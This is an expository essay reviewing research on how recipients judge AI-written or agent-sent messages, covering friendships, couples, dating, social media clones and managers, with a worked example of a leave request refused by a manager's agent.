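
### When hiding pays

A sender who uses AI can tell the recipient and take the penalty, or say nothing and hope. Let *c* be the cost of telling, *L* the loss if the recipient finds out anyway, and *p* the chance of that happening. Hiding pays as long as

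*p* × *L* < *c*.

Schilke and Reimann's experiments imply that the trust lost through exposure (*L*) is larger than the trust lost through disclosure (*c*). If *L* is three times *c*, a sender who hides the AI's role loses less trust on average when the chance of discovery is below one in three. A single message easily meets that condition, so the sender does better by not disclosing.

But people who write to each other regularly send many messages, and any of them could reveal that the sender used an AI agent. If each message carries a 2% chance of discovery, the chance of being discovered at least once in *n* messages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. After 20 messages the chance is 33.2%, just below one in three. After 21 it is 34.6%, and hiding has a larger expected loss than telling. After 100 it is about 87%, and the expected loss from hiding is 2.6 times the loss from telling.

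The result depends heavily on what the sender is penalized for and when. It assumes that telling brings a penalty of *c* once for the whole relationship, as when Owen mentions to Ruth that an agent handles his texts. Suppose instead that he has to label every message and incurs the full penalty each time, while being found out brings only three times that penalty, for the one message concerned. Hiding then has an expected penalty of 0.06*c* per message, compared with *c* for telling, so hiding is always better for him. The disclosure experiments mostly measured reactions to one message or one piece of work, so they can't establish which assumptions are more realistic. A friend who already knows about the agent probably doesn't react afresh to every text, but a label on a thank-you note could still hurt.

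The calculation also assumes that the chance of discovery is the same for every message, that one discovery doesn't make another more or less likely, and that the loss is the same whenever it comes. The last assumption is doubtful, because if Ruth finds out after two years, she has two years of kind messages to reconsider. *L* should therefore grow with time, and hiding should stop being worthwhile sooner. The calculation leaves out Owen's conscience and the option of writing to Ruth himself, which takes time but avoids both the penalty and the risk.

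The turning point depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the chance of discovery is 5% per message, hiding stops being the better choice at the 8th message. At 0.5%, that happens only at the 81st. If being found out did no more harm than telling, hiding would always be the better choice. Agents probably raise the chance of discovery per message, because a sender who hasn't read a message may later contradict it. They also send more messages, so a user may pass the original turning point, the 21st message, within weeks.

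A sender who would be better off telling the recipient may still never do it. Each time, hiding for one more message seems better because telling brings a certain penalty now, while hiding carries only a 2% chance of a loss three times as large. Each of these choices could be reasonable, yet after a hundred of them Owen could still be worse off than if he had told Ruth at the start. Telling also gets harder over time, because he would have to explain his earlier silence as well.

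Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people about hypothetical cases and found that readers considered disclosing AI use more necessary than writers did. Participants also thought it more necessary when the AI's words went directly into the text and when the writer hadn't deliberately steered them. Both are true of a message that an agent sends under a standing rule without the sender's review. If these judgments carry over to agents, recipients will feel most entitled to be told about the messages that senders have paid the least attention to.

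Senders who care only about their own reputation have little reason to meet that expectation while recipients suspect nothing. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can seem more articulate and polished without anyone thinking worse of them unless they admit to using AI, adding, "And why would they?" The disclosure penalty falls on people who are honest about using AI, which is one argument for legal duties to disclose. A rule that applied to everybody would at least stop an honest user from looking worse than a neighbor who uses AI secretly. Ruth would know which messages to discount, but she still couldn't learn from them what she used to learn about the people who sent them.

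## Apologies, love letters and vows handed to AI

People write apologies and letters of condolence largely to show what they feel, so Ruth judges Owen's affection partly by the ones he sends. She doesn't judge it by messages about which train he is on, so she loses nothing she relied on when his agent sends those. Psychologists in Britain have tested how much the kind of message matters when people judge somebody who used AI.

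### From computer code to wedding vows

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, report six studies with 3,935 British participants. They preregistered all six, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants gave their opinions of people who had used tools such as ChatGPT. Some had used them for practical tasks, such as writing computer code or planning a day's schedule. Others had used them for what the researchers call *socio-relational* tasks, which matter to a relationship, such as writing love letters, apology notes and wedding vows. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, also mentions a marriage proposal and a city tour planned for a friend.

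Participants often thought worse of people who used AI than of people who did the work themselves, especially for socio-relational tasks such as writing wedding vows. Someone who used AI for a personal message seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, and participants also thought less of the message itself. They were far less critical of people who used AI for coding or scheduling. A general dislike of people who use AI therefore can't explain the results, since it would have affected all the tasks equally.

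The researchers also compared using AI as a tool with handing it the whole task, and people who acknowledged using AI with people who didn't, according to an earlier version of the paper, also called *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*. A summary from the University of Kent says that people who used AI for personal messages made a worse impression even when they finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. So a groom who asks ChatGPT for a first draft of his vows, rewrites it and tells his bride would probably still make a somewhat worse impression. Schilke and Reimann found much the same at work, where trust fell even if a human had reviewed what the AI produced.

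In these studies, full delegation is the closest case to a message sent without review. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a love letter and hands over the result has contributed none of the wording and probably little of the content. There is some evidence that recipients react worse to this than to partial help. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) cites experiments on intimate messages by Fan and colleagues, in which greater AI involvement weakened recipients' sense of the effort, authorship and authenticity behind a message. A brief disclosure from the sender only partly offset this. If recipients' opinions keep falling as the sender does less, they should react worst to a message that an agent sends without review.

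But recipients could also judge it less harshly. A groom who has ChatGPT write his vows has thought about that occasion and decided not to use his own words. Owen made no such decision about Ruth, because he set one rule for all his close friends weeks earlier. She might conclude that he is careless with his friends in general without feeling that she matters less to him than the others. The studies can't settle this, because the people in them used AI for a particular task and didn't leave an agent to decide when to write.

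The gap between practical and personal tasks should reassure people who use agents mainly for arrangements, but one message can be both practical and personal. The agent's reply to Ruth's dinner invitation was mostly scheduling, and it became risky only when the agent added a question about the operation. If it had written only that Owen could come on Saturday, Ruth would have had much less reason to feel deceived. An agent that sends messages without review should probably leave out warm additions, even though they make the message nicer.

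### From effort to care

Claessens and his colleagues explain their results mainly by what effort implies. The work put into a message is an *effort signal* if the recipient can judge from it how much the sender cares. The argument has four steps:

1. Ruth can't observe directly how much Owen cares about her, so she judges it from what he does.
2. A personal message takes time and thought, and people usually spend more of both on those they care about.
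3. AI can produce a similar message with very little of either.
4. Once Ruth knows that AI wrote a message, she therefore has less reason to think that Owen cares.

Doubts about machine-written love letters predate AI. Collins mentions George Bernard Shaw's play *Candida*, in which a character jokes about a device that could produce love letters without effort, then doubts that such letters would mean anything.

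The British studies support the last step fairly directly. When someone put less effort into a personal task, participants took it as a sign that the result was less the person's own and that the person cared less about it. They also seem to have valued the time and energy for their own sake. Vice's *Your friends will hate you if you use AI to write texts* describes a 2023 American experiment with similar results. In it, 208 adults wrote to a fictional good friend called Taylor about a situation such as a conflict or a need for emotional support. Those who learned that AI had helped with Taylor's reply found it less appropriate, and were less satisfied with the friendship, than those who thought Taylor had written it alone.

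According to The Decoder, these judgments depended on how much effort participants thought Taylor had made and had nothing to do with the quality of the reply. Help from another person did as much harm as help from AI, since the helper's effort wasn't Taylor's. This counts against the view that recipients object to machines as such.

Writing involves several kinds of effort, and AI doesn't always remove the same ones. The table breaks some examples down.

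| What the sender used | Thought of this recipient now | Worked out what to tell them | Found the words | Read the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bought card, signed | Yes | A little | No | Yes |
| AI translation of the sender's own letter | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one language | Perhaps unable to |
| AI correction of a dyslexic writer's note | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| A prompt that took an hour | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
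| A one-line prompt, result unchanged | Yes | Hardly | No | Probably |
| An agent with a standing rule | No | No | No | No |

Bought cards are the obvious challenge to the argument, since the sender didn't write the verse and few recipients mind. In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), Claessens acknowledges that people already use cards and borrowed poems, but says something about the effortlessness of AI puts others off. Sending a card does take some effort, because the sender has to remember the birthday, go to a shop and choose one, but picking a card can take less time than writing a good prompt. A more likely explanation is that recipients know the sender didn't write the verse, so they don't give credit that they later have to take back.

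Openness can't be the whole explanation either, because the results for honest users suggest that an admittedly AI-written birthday poem doesn't do as well as a card. Custom may explain part of the difference, since people have long known what a signed card means but don't yet agree on what a poem from ChatGPT means.

Suppose Owen writes a love letter in English and has AI translate it for a partner who reads only Portuguese. He can't review the translation, but he chose everything the letter was meant to convey, so by the effort argument he should face almost no penalty. Claessens agrees that couples without a shared native language may be exceptions, as may people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. This seems right, but it is his opinion and not a result of the experiments, in which good reasons for using AI didn't remove the penalty.

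A dyslexic writer may spend longer on a note with AI's help than a fluent writer spends without it. But a recipient who sees only a label saying that AI helped could easily assume the writer was lazy, and the writer would have to reveal the dyslexia to correct that impression. A rule that requires the label but leaves no room for an explanation would be hardest on some of the people with the best reasons to use AI.

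A similar problem arises when somebody spends an hour prompting the AI, telling it about a friendship, rejecting drafts and adding memories. The recipient sees only a polished letter that could have taken ten seconds. The sender can mention the hour, but the recipient has to trust that it's true. Zhu and Molnar point out that words, tone and sentence structure all reveal something about the writer, and even a recipient who believes the sender can't tell which of these choices were the sender's.

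Suppose Owen instead spends an hour teaching his agent how to treat his friends, and the agent then sends 200 messages. That is 18 seconds per message, none of it spent thinking about how Ruth was that evening. If recipients care more about attention to themselves than about total hours, they won't give him much credit for careful setup.

Apologies and vows raise a further difficulty because saying the words is part of apologizing or making a vow. Wang and Luppi note that an apology or a declaration of love does more than report a feeling, so having AI write it can seem to change the act itself. A groom who reads out AI-written vows has at least made them in front of witnesses. It's much less clear that Matt Robb apologized to the buyer who came for his keyboard. Muse sent the apology from Robb's account, and Robb hadn't seen it and didn't yet know that anything had gone wrong.

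### Guilt and double standards among senders

People often feel uneasy about sending AI-written messages. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined sending appreciation emails, birthday cards or love letters. They felt guiltier when they imagined that AI had written the message than when they imagined writing it themselves. Danielle Hass, who ran the experiments for her doctorate, told ABC News that people who had used AI before felt just as guilty as people who hadn't.

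The researchers attribute the guilt to a *source-credit discrepancy*, a gap between who wrote the message and who appears to have written it. Their comparisons support this. Participants felt no guilt about a card with a printed message, where there is no such gap, but felt just as guilty when a friend secretly wrote the message as when AI did. They felt less guilty if the message was never delivered, so that nobody was misled, or if the recipient was only an acquaintance. In her dissertation, *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, Hass (2026) likewise concludes that people feel guilty because they see the act as dishonest.

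Senders and recipients therefore seem to object to somewhat different things. Senders are bothered by the dishonesty, which ends when they confess. Recipients also mind the lack of effort, and a confession only confirms it. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass says that telling the recipient would probably reduce guilt, but a hurt reaction could make it worse. Someone who confesses mainly to feel better may be passing the discomfort on to the recipient.

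All these participants imagined sending a specific message to a specific person. Guilt can stop someone in that situation before they paste in the love letter. People who set a standing rule rarely face that moment. Owen made one decision on a settings screen, without thinking of any particular friend, and he was asleep when the agent wrote to Ruth. He may not feel guilty until she thanks him for asking about her mother. If his case is typical, agents could send many messages that their users would have been ashamed to send one at a time.

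People don't seem to excuse their own use of AI more readily than other people's. For *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations for one's own*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed representative samples in the UK and the US about tools that alter text, voices or video. In the US study, 765 people rated how acceptable it was to use such tools, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who rated their own use gave it 52.9 on average, while those who rated other people's gave it 57.6. This fits Hass's finding that people feel bad about using AI themselves.

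Participants said they were less likely than other people to use the tools. The US participants rated their own likelihood at 40.4 out of 100 and other people's at 71.4. On a five-point scale, the 477 UK participants rated themselves at 2.80 and others at 3.73. The researchers conclude that people overestimate how much others use AI. That may be true, but they didn't measure actual use, and participants could equally have understated their own. Some may also have taken the question about "others" to mean whether anyone at all would use the tools.

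People also expected their own use of AI to follow their principles more closely than other people's use would. In the US study, a person who rated the tools 10 points more acceptable was 7.8 points more likely to expect to use them, but only 3.4 points more likely to expect others to. Purcell and colleagues call this an expectation that others will use AI irresponsibly. The gap could also arise because people know their own plans better than a stranger's, and because strangers may have different views about what is acceptable.

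Secrecy made a clear difference only in the UK, where participants compared open and secret use directly and rated open use more acceptable, at 3.41 against 2.72 out of 5. In the US, where each participant saw only one version, the scores were 56.9 and 53.6 out of 100, a gap that could be due to chance. People may object to secret use mainly when reminded that it could have been open.

These expectations seem to conflict with Zhu and Molnar's finding that recipients who hear nothing about AI don't suspect its use. Both can be true, because a person can believe that other people use AI a great deal and still not think of it when a kind message arrives from a friend. Ruth could therefore be shocked into doubting Owen's messages just by applying to him what she already assumes about everyone else.

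### What couples say about it

To find accounts of AI in real relationships, Wang and Luppi collected 131 public posts, videos and articles from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 62 came from people who had used AI with a partner and 26 from partners on the receiving end. The rest were commentary, advice, satire and promotion. Wang and Luppi call a relationship a *covert triad* when it appears to have two members but an AI also takes part, and only one of them knows. The AI must do some of the interpreting, such as working out what the partner meant or proposing what to say, so one that only fixes spelling doesn't count.

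Users usually defended their use of AI by saying it had translated a feeling they already had. One was sorry but couldn't apologize without sounding defensive. Another compared AI to a greeting card, where the thought is what counts. Wang and Luppi call the work of putting a feeling into words *articulation labor* and argue that users can hand it over to AI while the feeling remains their own. But the feeling and the wording aren't always separate. One person couldn't tell anger from hurt until ChatGPT asked a question about it, so the AI had some influence on the feeling too.

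This defense is reasonable for an approved draft, but it doesn't work for a message the sender has never read. Owen could tell Ruth only that he cares about her in general and that the agent expressed this for him. She might accept that from an old friend, but it is very different from Owen asking her the question himself, which is what she thought he had done.

Many of the receiving partners had found out on their own, and they were often furious. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and every apology over several months. The most popular reply to her post objected mainly to the lying. Another person felt "tricked and betrayed" after opening up to a man whose responses had come from AI. These discoveries changed how people saw months of earlier messages, which supports the suspicion that discovery does more damage the later it comes. One recipient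 noticed that the long, emotional messages "started to sound identical", so a heavy user may give himself away by sending so many.

A few people reacted much better. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it helped them start some difficult conversations, and she came to see it as a sign that he cared. Another couple, who kept having the same argument about chores, turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to explain each side to the other. The woman found this helpful "because neither of us had to be the bad guy". Both partners could hear everything the AI said, so nothing it said was hidden from either of them.

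Negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones in the collection, but this is weak evidence about couples in general. The researchers searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they acknowledge that this probably favored hidden and disputed use. People with a grievance are also more likely to post than people who didn't mind. Nearly all the accounts concern someone who consulted a chatbot before replying, so they are evidence about assisted messages.

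### When AI gives only advice

Interview findings are less negative, partly because they concern a different use of AI. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle a situation with a friend, partner or relative. They generally wrote the final message themselves. Many found AI's wording too artificial for close relationships but were happy to use it for polite messages at work.

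About half said that AI had little or no effect on their relationships. Lisa, for example, thought it had neither improved nor worsened hers. The other half reported benefits. Coco had lost all her money to a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. The AI suggested they were probably worried, and after she explained her feelings to them, the tension eased and she began telling them more. Jimmy said he had a girlfriend because AI had helped him understand hints he would otherwise have missed.

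People who found the advice helpful tended to use it less over time, often because they had learned to manage without it. Users don't learn this when an agent answers for them. If an agent had made peace with Coco's parents while she slept, she wouldn't have learned why they reacted as they did, and she would still have been upset after her parents reconciled with her.

Most participants also said they would take a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort, which is nearly the opposite of what Claessens and colleagues found. Kelly almost cried when she discovered that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her. The findings may differ partly because Kelly's mother was spending time trying to understand her daughter, while somebody who pastes in a love letter is mostly saving time. The interviewees also had reason to be lenient, since they all used AI for advice themselves, but a few still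 called such use a shortcut or a "perfunctory act".

The interviews covered people who had sought advice but not the people they then talked to, who can be less enthusiastic. Advice may improve what someone says and still leave the other person feeling outnumbered. Wang and Luppi quote a man whose girlfriend kept consulting ChatGPT about their relationship and who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" during arguments.

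### Dating by chatbot

On a dating app, two people may have only messages to judge each other by until they meet. *Chatfishing* is a nickname for letting AI write those messages, after catfishing, in which someone invents a false identity. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to any use of tools such as ChatGPT or Claude to write or polish dating messages. It cites a survey in which 26% of US singles had used AI to help with their dating lives. That figure is a poor measure of how many hand over whole conversations, since help with a dating life could mean a better profile or an idea for where to meet.

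The clearest report of a complete handover to AI comes from a confession box that the artist Olivia Tai put in San Francisco's Alamo Square to collect people's secrets about AI. ABC News quotes one slip that read, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Nobody can check the claim, and it may have been a joke. If it's true, the writer probably still copied each text across and had a chance to read it. An agent with access to a person's messages could remove that step, and the texts would go out unreviewed.

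There is very little evidence about how first dates go after AI-written conversations, and there seems to be no study comparing them with dates that follow human-written ones. Wang and Luppi mention a *Guardian* feature whose interviewees felt "deceived" when they learned that intimate messages from a match had involved AI. But a handful of press interviews can't show how often such dates go badly, especially since they leave out people who never found out.

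There is still reason to expect trouble at a first meeting, because the person has to live up to a conversation they may not have read, let alone written. Coco used AI only for advice, but she had a similar worry and wondered whether people would accept the "real me". A match may not realize that AI is the cause, though, because plenty of people are wittier in text than in person. An awkward first date is therefore weak evidence of a chatbot, much weaker than forgetting a promise made in the messages, such as to bring dessert. Paid ghostwriters created the same risk before chatbots did, but their price limited how many dating-app users hired them.

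### Clones that answer friends

An AI clone is a program that uses a particular person's messages or posts to imitate them. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, asked 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight imagined uses. One clone would comment on and like friends' posts to make its owner seem active, and another would make up and deliver excuses for turning down invitations. These uses are close to what an agent does under a standing rule, and the study is unusual in asking both sides about them.

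Fourteen participants considered having a clone, and six of them each recruited three friends. The researchers built each clone, a chatbot, from 100 of the person's messages. Each friend talked for five minutes with the clone of the person who had recruited them, knowing that it was AI. The people who had been cloned then read the conversations.

Ten of the 14 liked the idea of a clone that would maintain their relationships. One wanted to support his friends without constantly checking whether anyone had posted. Several friends were less pleased, because they would still be putting in their own time while the clone's owner put in almost none. One said this could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. More contact could therefore leave a friend feeling less valued. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, by contrast, everyone had an agent, so the effort was not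 one-sided.

Friends also expected a clone to shape their impression of its owner, especially if they liked the clone and didn't know the owner well. This makes dating the riskiest use for a clone, because a match has no earlier impression of the owner to compare it with. An old friend is more likely to notice that something is wrong, but may then trust the owner less. Several participants thought that just knowing about clones would make them warier of everybody online. Some owners expected to start behaving more like their clones so that nobody would notice a difference.

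Participants mostly reacted to sketches. They also had one short conversation with a clone, which nobody tried to pass off as a person. The chatbots ran on GPT-4 in early 2024 and were far less capable than current agents. A friend who learned they had been talking to a clone for months might react much more strongly than these participants.

Owners and friends also differed on what they would do after a mistake. The owners expected to take the blame and sort things out with the friend directly. The friends said they would usually let it pass, unless the problem was serious and the friendship close. Owen might be willing to apologize for a mistake his agent made in a message to an acquaintance, but never hear about it.

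## Managers who let AI write or answer for them

The friends in the clone study said they would usually overlook an agent's mistake. Employees have stronger reasons to keep quiet, because a manager who sends an unfeeling message also decides on their raises and time off. Employees can lose trust in a manager without showing it, so most of what researchers know comes from surveys that people could answer honestly without risk.

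### Praise the boss didn't write

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the US who spent at least half their working time at a computer. Each participant saw one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals, according to Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. Participants had to imagine either that their supervisor had sent the email or that they had sent it themselves. AI's role ranged from light editing to writing most of the text from a short prompt, and some versions showed the prompt. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* adds that the researchers pointed out the passages AI had written or edited.

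University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 93% of participants considered a supervisor the author of an email that AI had only touched up, compared with 25% when AI had written most of it and the prompt was hidden. The share who considered the supervisor sincere was 83% after light use of AI and 40% to 52% after heavy use. Participants also saw heavy users as less caring and less competent, and some said a manager should be able to write a simple email without help. Even so, most did not object to a supervisor using AI heavily for this kind of message.

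They judged themselves much less harshly, and rated their own use of AI about the same however much it had contributed. Cardon's explanation is that people assume they have read through their own email and made it sound like them, but imagine that a manager didn't want to take the time. If he's right, people judge the sender of an AI-assisted message more harshly partly because they suspect the sender barely looked at it, and that suspicion would be correct for a manager whose agent sends praise unreviewed.

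It's unclear how much of the harshness is due to rank, because no version of the email came from a colleague at the participant's own level. People may be hard on bosses specifically, or on everyone except themselves. Purcell and colleagues found no sign that people were more lenient toward themselves when asked how acceptable their own use of AI tools was in general. Perhaps that leniency appears only when people have a particular email in mind.

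Coman says there is a tension between how people see the message and how they see its sender. Participants found the heavily assisted emails at least as effective as the supervisor's lightly edited one, though only 69% to 73% called them professional, compared with 95% for the lightly edited email. At most 52% thought the sender of a heavily assisted email was sincere, so at least a sixth of readers must have found the email professional without finding the manager sincere.

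Readers can judge the grammar, tone and structure of a manager's email from the text, but to judge its sincerity they need to know whether she noticed what the team had done and thought it deserved some of her time. Fluent praise generated from a one-line prompt is poor evidence of that. One respondent quoted by HR Dive objected that a boss who praises the team and then asks for even more work "could not even be bothered" to write the message.

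Heavy use of AI therefore made supervisors seem less capable and less honest, as well as less well-meaning. The study tested only a congratulatory message, though, and many participants said they would mind AI use less in a factual update or a reminder.

### An email nobody checked

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested a less emotional message in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. In their preregistered experiment at Macquarie University in Sydney, participants read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT supported remote work. They then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had partly written it and used an AI tool to refine it, or that an AI tool had written it "without any assistance or oversight by JT".

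The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the 547 people who correctly answered a question about who had written the text. Authenticity means how much the text seemed to express what JT really believed. The last column shows how likely participants were to use the information to form their own opinion.

| Text and writer | JT's trustworthiness | Authenticity | Willingness to rely on it |
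|---|---|---|---|
| Email, JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 |
| Email, JT with AI | 5.38 | 5.39 | 5.46 |
| Email, AI alone | 4.11 | 4.12 | 4.23 |
| Post, JT alone | 5.59 | 5.75 | 5.20 |
| Post, JT with AI | 4.80 | 5.20 | 4.74 |
| Post, AI alone | 4.15 | 4.36 | 4.30 |

When AI helped JT write the email, trust in JT fell by 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. It fell by a further 1.27 points when AI wrote the whole email. On social media, trust fell by 0.79 points when AI only helped. Schilke and Reimann had found that trust fell even when people said AI had only proofread their work, so the drop for the email is unusually small. Participants may expect colleagues to use such tools at work, whereas one participant wanted social media posts to be "from the heart".

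Authenticity was slightly lower for assisted texts than for human ones when the researchers combined the email and the post. Willingness to rely on the content didn't clearly differ between the two, but it fell by about a point or more when AI had written the text alone. Participants gave an argument less weight because of who had written it, though its wording was the same. A manager who lets an agent explain a new policy might therefore lose some of the explanation's force as well as some personal trust. (The researchers asked only what people would do with the information and didn't observe them using it.)

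JT's unsupervised email is closer to an unreviewed message than anything in the experiments on Alex or John. But JT neither helped write the email nor checked it, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the damage. Separating them would require another group of people who learned that AI wrote the whole email and that JT then read and approved it.

People also disagreed widely about the unsupervised email, though its average trust score was close to the middle of the scale. One reader thought JT believed in working from home regardless of who wrote the text, while another felt that JT "may cut corners a lot". In the AI-only groups, 22.3% of people failed the question about who wrote the text, compared with 4.1% in the human-only groups, but the findings held when the researchers included everyone they had excluded. JT wasn't the readers' manager, and none of them depended on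 JT for anything.

Some of the penalty may come from a low opinion of people who use AI at work for any purpose. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people that AI users expect and receive worse judgments of their competence and motivation. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, notes that the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI. The experiments were about employees and job candidates in general, and none asked participants to judge a message.

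### What managers would hand over

Managers seem to anticipate these reactions. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) reports four preregistered studies with 2,507 people about letting an AI assistant deal with staff directly, rather than help a manager write. In one study, 302 managers would have let an AI assistant handle an average of 41% of routine contact with their teams, such as schedule updates, and a human assistant 49%. They would have delegated less to the AI partly because they expected it to make them look less caring.

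In another study, 599 managers believed they were about to lead a real team online. For each of six topics, they chose whether to ask for feedback themselves or have an AI assistant call the team members. They chose the assistant 71% of the time for operational topics such as deadlines, and still chose it 31% of the time for sensitive ones such as bullying.

Participants were also more willing to delegate when the AI sounded warm. In a third study, 1,199 people saw an AI-written reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Those who saw a warm reply would have used the assistant for 32% of their communication with staff, compared with 22% for those who saw a distant one. This is a little worrying, because the studies recorded managers' choices and not employees' reactions. A warm reply may reassure the manager about delegating but do little for an overwhelmed employee who knows software wrote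 it.

Some executives have gone further and are having AI doubles made to talk to employees for them. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications, and decided to let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta is building a photorealistic Zuckerberg to interact with staff in his place. Executives say such doubles make them more accessible. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), the social scientist Julie Carpenter objects that workers fear AI will replace them while their bosses consider themselves special enough to need copies.

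Chief executives who let AI answer for them may get less credit for the answers they write themselves, because employees may suspect that AI wrote those too. In *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024), employees of one firm read answers from their chief executive and from an AI trained on the chief executive's earlier communications. They identified the source correctly 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. They found answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, even if the chief executive had. In a second study, with members of the public, labeling an answer as AI was enough to lower its rating.

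### Trust borrowed from the manager

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if ordinary managers had such doubles, which they call manager clone agents. They held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, aged 24 to 45, from fields including design, healthcare and government. Participants recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, then wrote short stories in which a clone took the manager's place. The other participants responded in character as managers or workers. The study recorded people's expectations about a technology that few of them could have experienced, and did not measure trust in a working clone.

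Participants expected employees to trust a manager's AI clone at first because they trusted the manager. One manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic agent, since it would be like talking to someone they knew. He also preferred it to a human stand-in, who might distort the message. This trust depends on the assumption that the clone will say what the manager would have said. Another manager doubted that it would, because nobody can put "a lifetime of experience into a knowledge base".

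Employees would also have trouble telling whether the manager or the clone had written to them. Workers said they would feel unimportant or unworthy of the manager's time if a clone met with them one-on-one. "Why would I respect you?" one asked of a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him.

An AI clone of a manager could gradually weaken trust even if it never made a mistake. Employees trust the clone because of their past dealings with the manager, but the more it does, the less they deal with the manager directly. One worker expected to miss the small talk before meetings, where she thought people got to know each other. A manager wrote a story in which he could no longer remember his new employees' names or faces.

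New employees have no past dealings with their manager, so they would have the least reason to trust a clone. Yet a company vice president in the workshops thought a clone could take over onboarding completely because it was repetitive. It is repetitive only for the manager, though, and a worker early in her career said onboarding was exactly when she would want a real person.

### When the recipient can't walk away

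The buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard left a bad rating, and Ruth can stop inviting Owen, but an employee who dislikes dealing with a manager's agent usually has to keep answering it. Participants in the workshops expected employers to replace workers who refused, except perhaps where talent was scarce. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but employees are vulnerable to their managers whether they are willing or not. A manager can therefore learn very little about employees' trust from their prompt, polite replies to the agent.

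Employees may lose chances to advance as well as a feeling of closeness. One worker described weekly updates and casual chats with her boss as chances to show what her work had achieved, which she needed to do if she wanted a promotion. An agent might answer her questions faster but still leave her worse off, unless her manager learned about her work in some other way. The manager doesn't lose a comparable opportunity. Managers also disliked the idea of workers using agents to communicate with them, and one said they wouldn't want workers to put such a layer between themselves and the boss.

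Blame is likely to be unequal too. One manager worried about coming back to find himself blamed for what his agent had said, while a worker expected to "take the fall" if she revised her work on the agent's advice and it went wrong. Both could happen, but the manager can reverse the agent's decision, though that won't give the worker back the week she spent following it.

A manager's power can also make workers welcome an agent. Several workers hesitated to bother a busy manager, and one pointed out that an agent wouldn't lose its temper. People might find it easier to ask software for some things they don't dare ask a boss. But that depends on what the agent passes on. If it keeps every question for the manager to read, a nervous employee has more reason to be careful than when talking with the manager over coffee.

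Researchers don't yet know how much a manager's power adds to the penalty for using AI. Cardon and Coman did not compare managers with peers, and Sahebi and colleagues gave JT no authority over anyone. An experiment could test this by sending the same AI-written refusal from a manager and from a colleague, then measuring whose reputation suffers more.

### A refused leave request

Participants named leave requests among the routine tasks they would hand to a clone, and Raveendhran and colleagues note that AI assistants at the consulting firm Accenture already communicate with employees about leave. Suppose Helen asks her manager, Martin, for a Friday off to take her father to the hospital. Martin's agent handles leave requests and allows no more than two people on his team to be away at once. Two already have that Friday off. Within a minute, without Martin reading her request or the reply,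 the agent answers in his name, "Sorry, we're too short-staffed that day. Hope you can find another date!"

The reply would look the same if Helen's manager had read her request and refused it himself, but she should draw different conclusions and act differently in that case.

| What happened | What it tells Helen about Martin | Her best next step |
|---|---|---|
| Martin read the request and refused | He knew about her father and put staffing first | Offer to swap days, or appeal to someone else |
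| Martin approved the agent's draft without reading her reason | He was careless with this request | Point out the reason |
| The agent applied his rule | He set a limit, perhaps months ago | Ask him for an exception |
| The agent made its own guess | He lets it guess about leave | Ask him to decide |

Helen needs to know who decided. If she thinks Martin did, she will conclude that he heard about her father and still said no, and she will trust his goodwill less than if a staffing rule had decided. The friendly wording makes this worse because it sounds as if a person considered her request. A plain message saying that two people are already away and that the agent applied the team's limit would give her much less reason to resent him. She might prefer a rule that treats everyone alike to a manager who makes exceptions for his favorites.

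Helen also needs to know who can change the decision. If the agent can't make exceptions, she could spend an afternoon explaining her father's condition to software that can't help. One manager in the workshops proposed setting fixed limits on what her agent could decide and handling everything else herself. Workers wanted a right to ask for a human, and one suggested that a union or another third party could handle appeals. If Martin can overrule his agent's approval, Helen also needs to know when it is final before she books anything she can't cancel.

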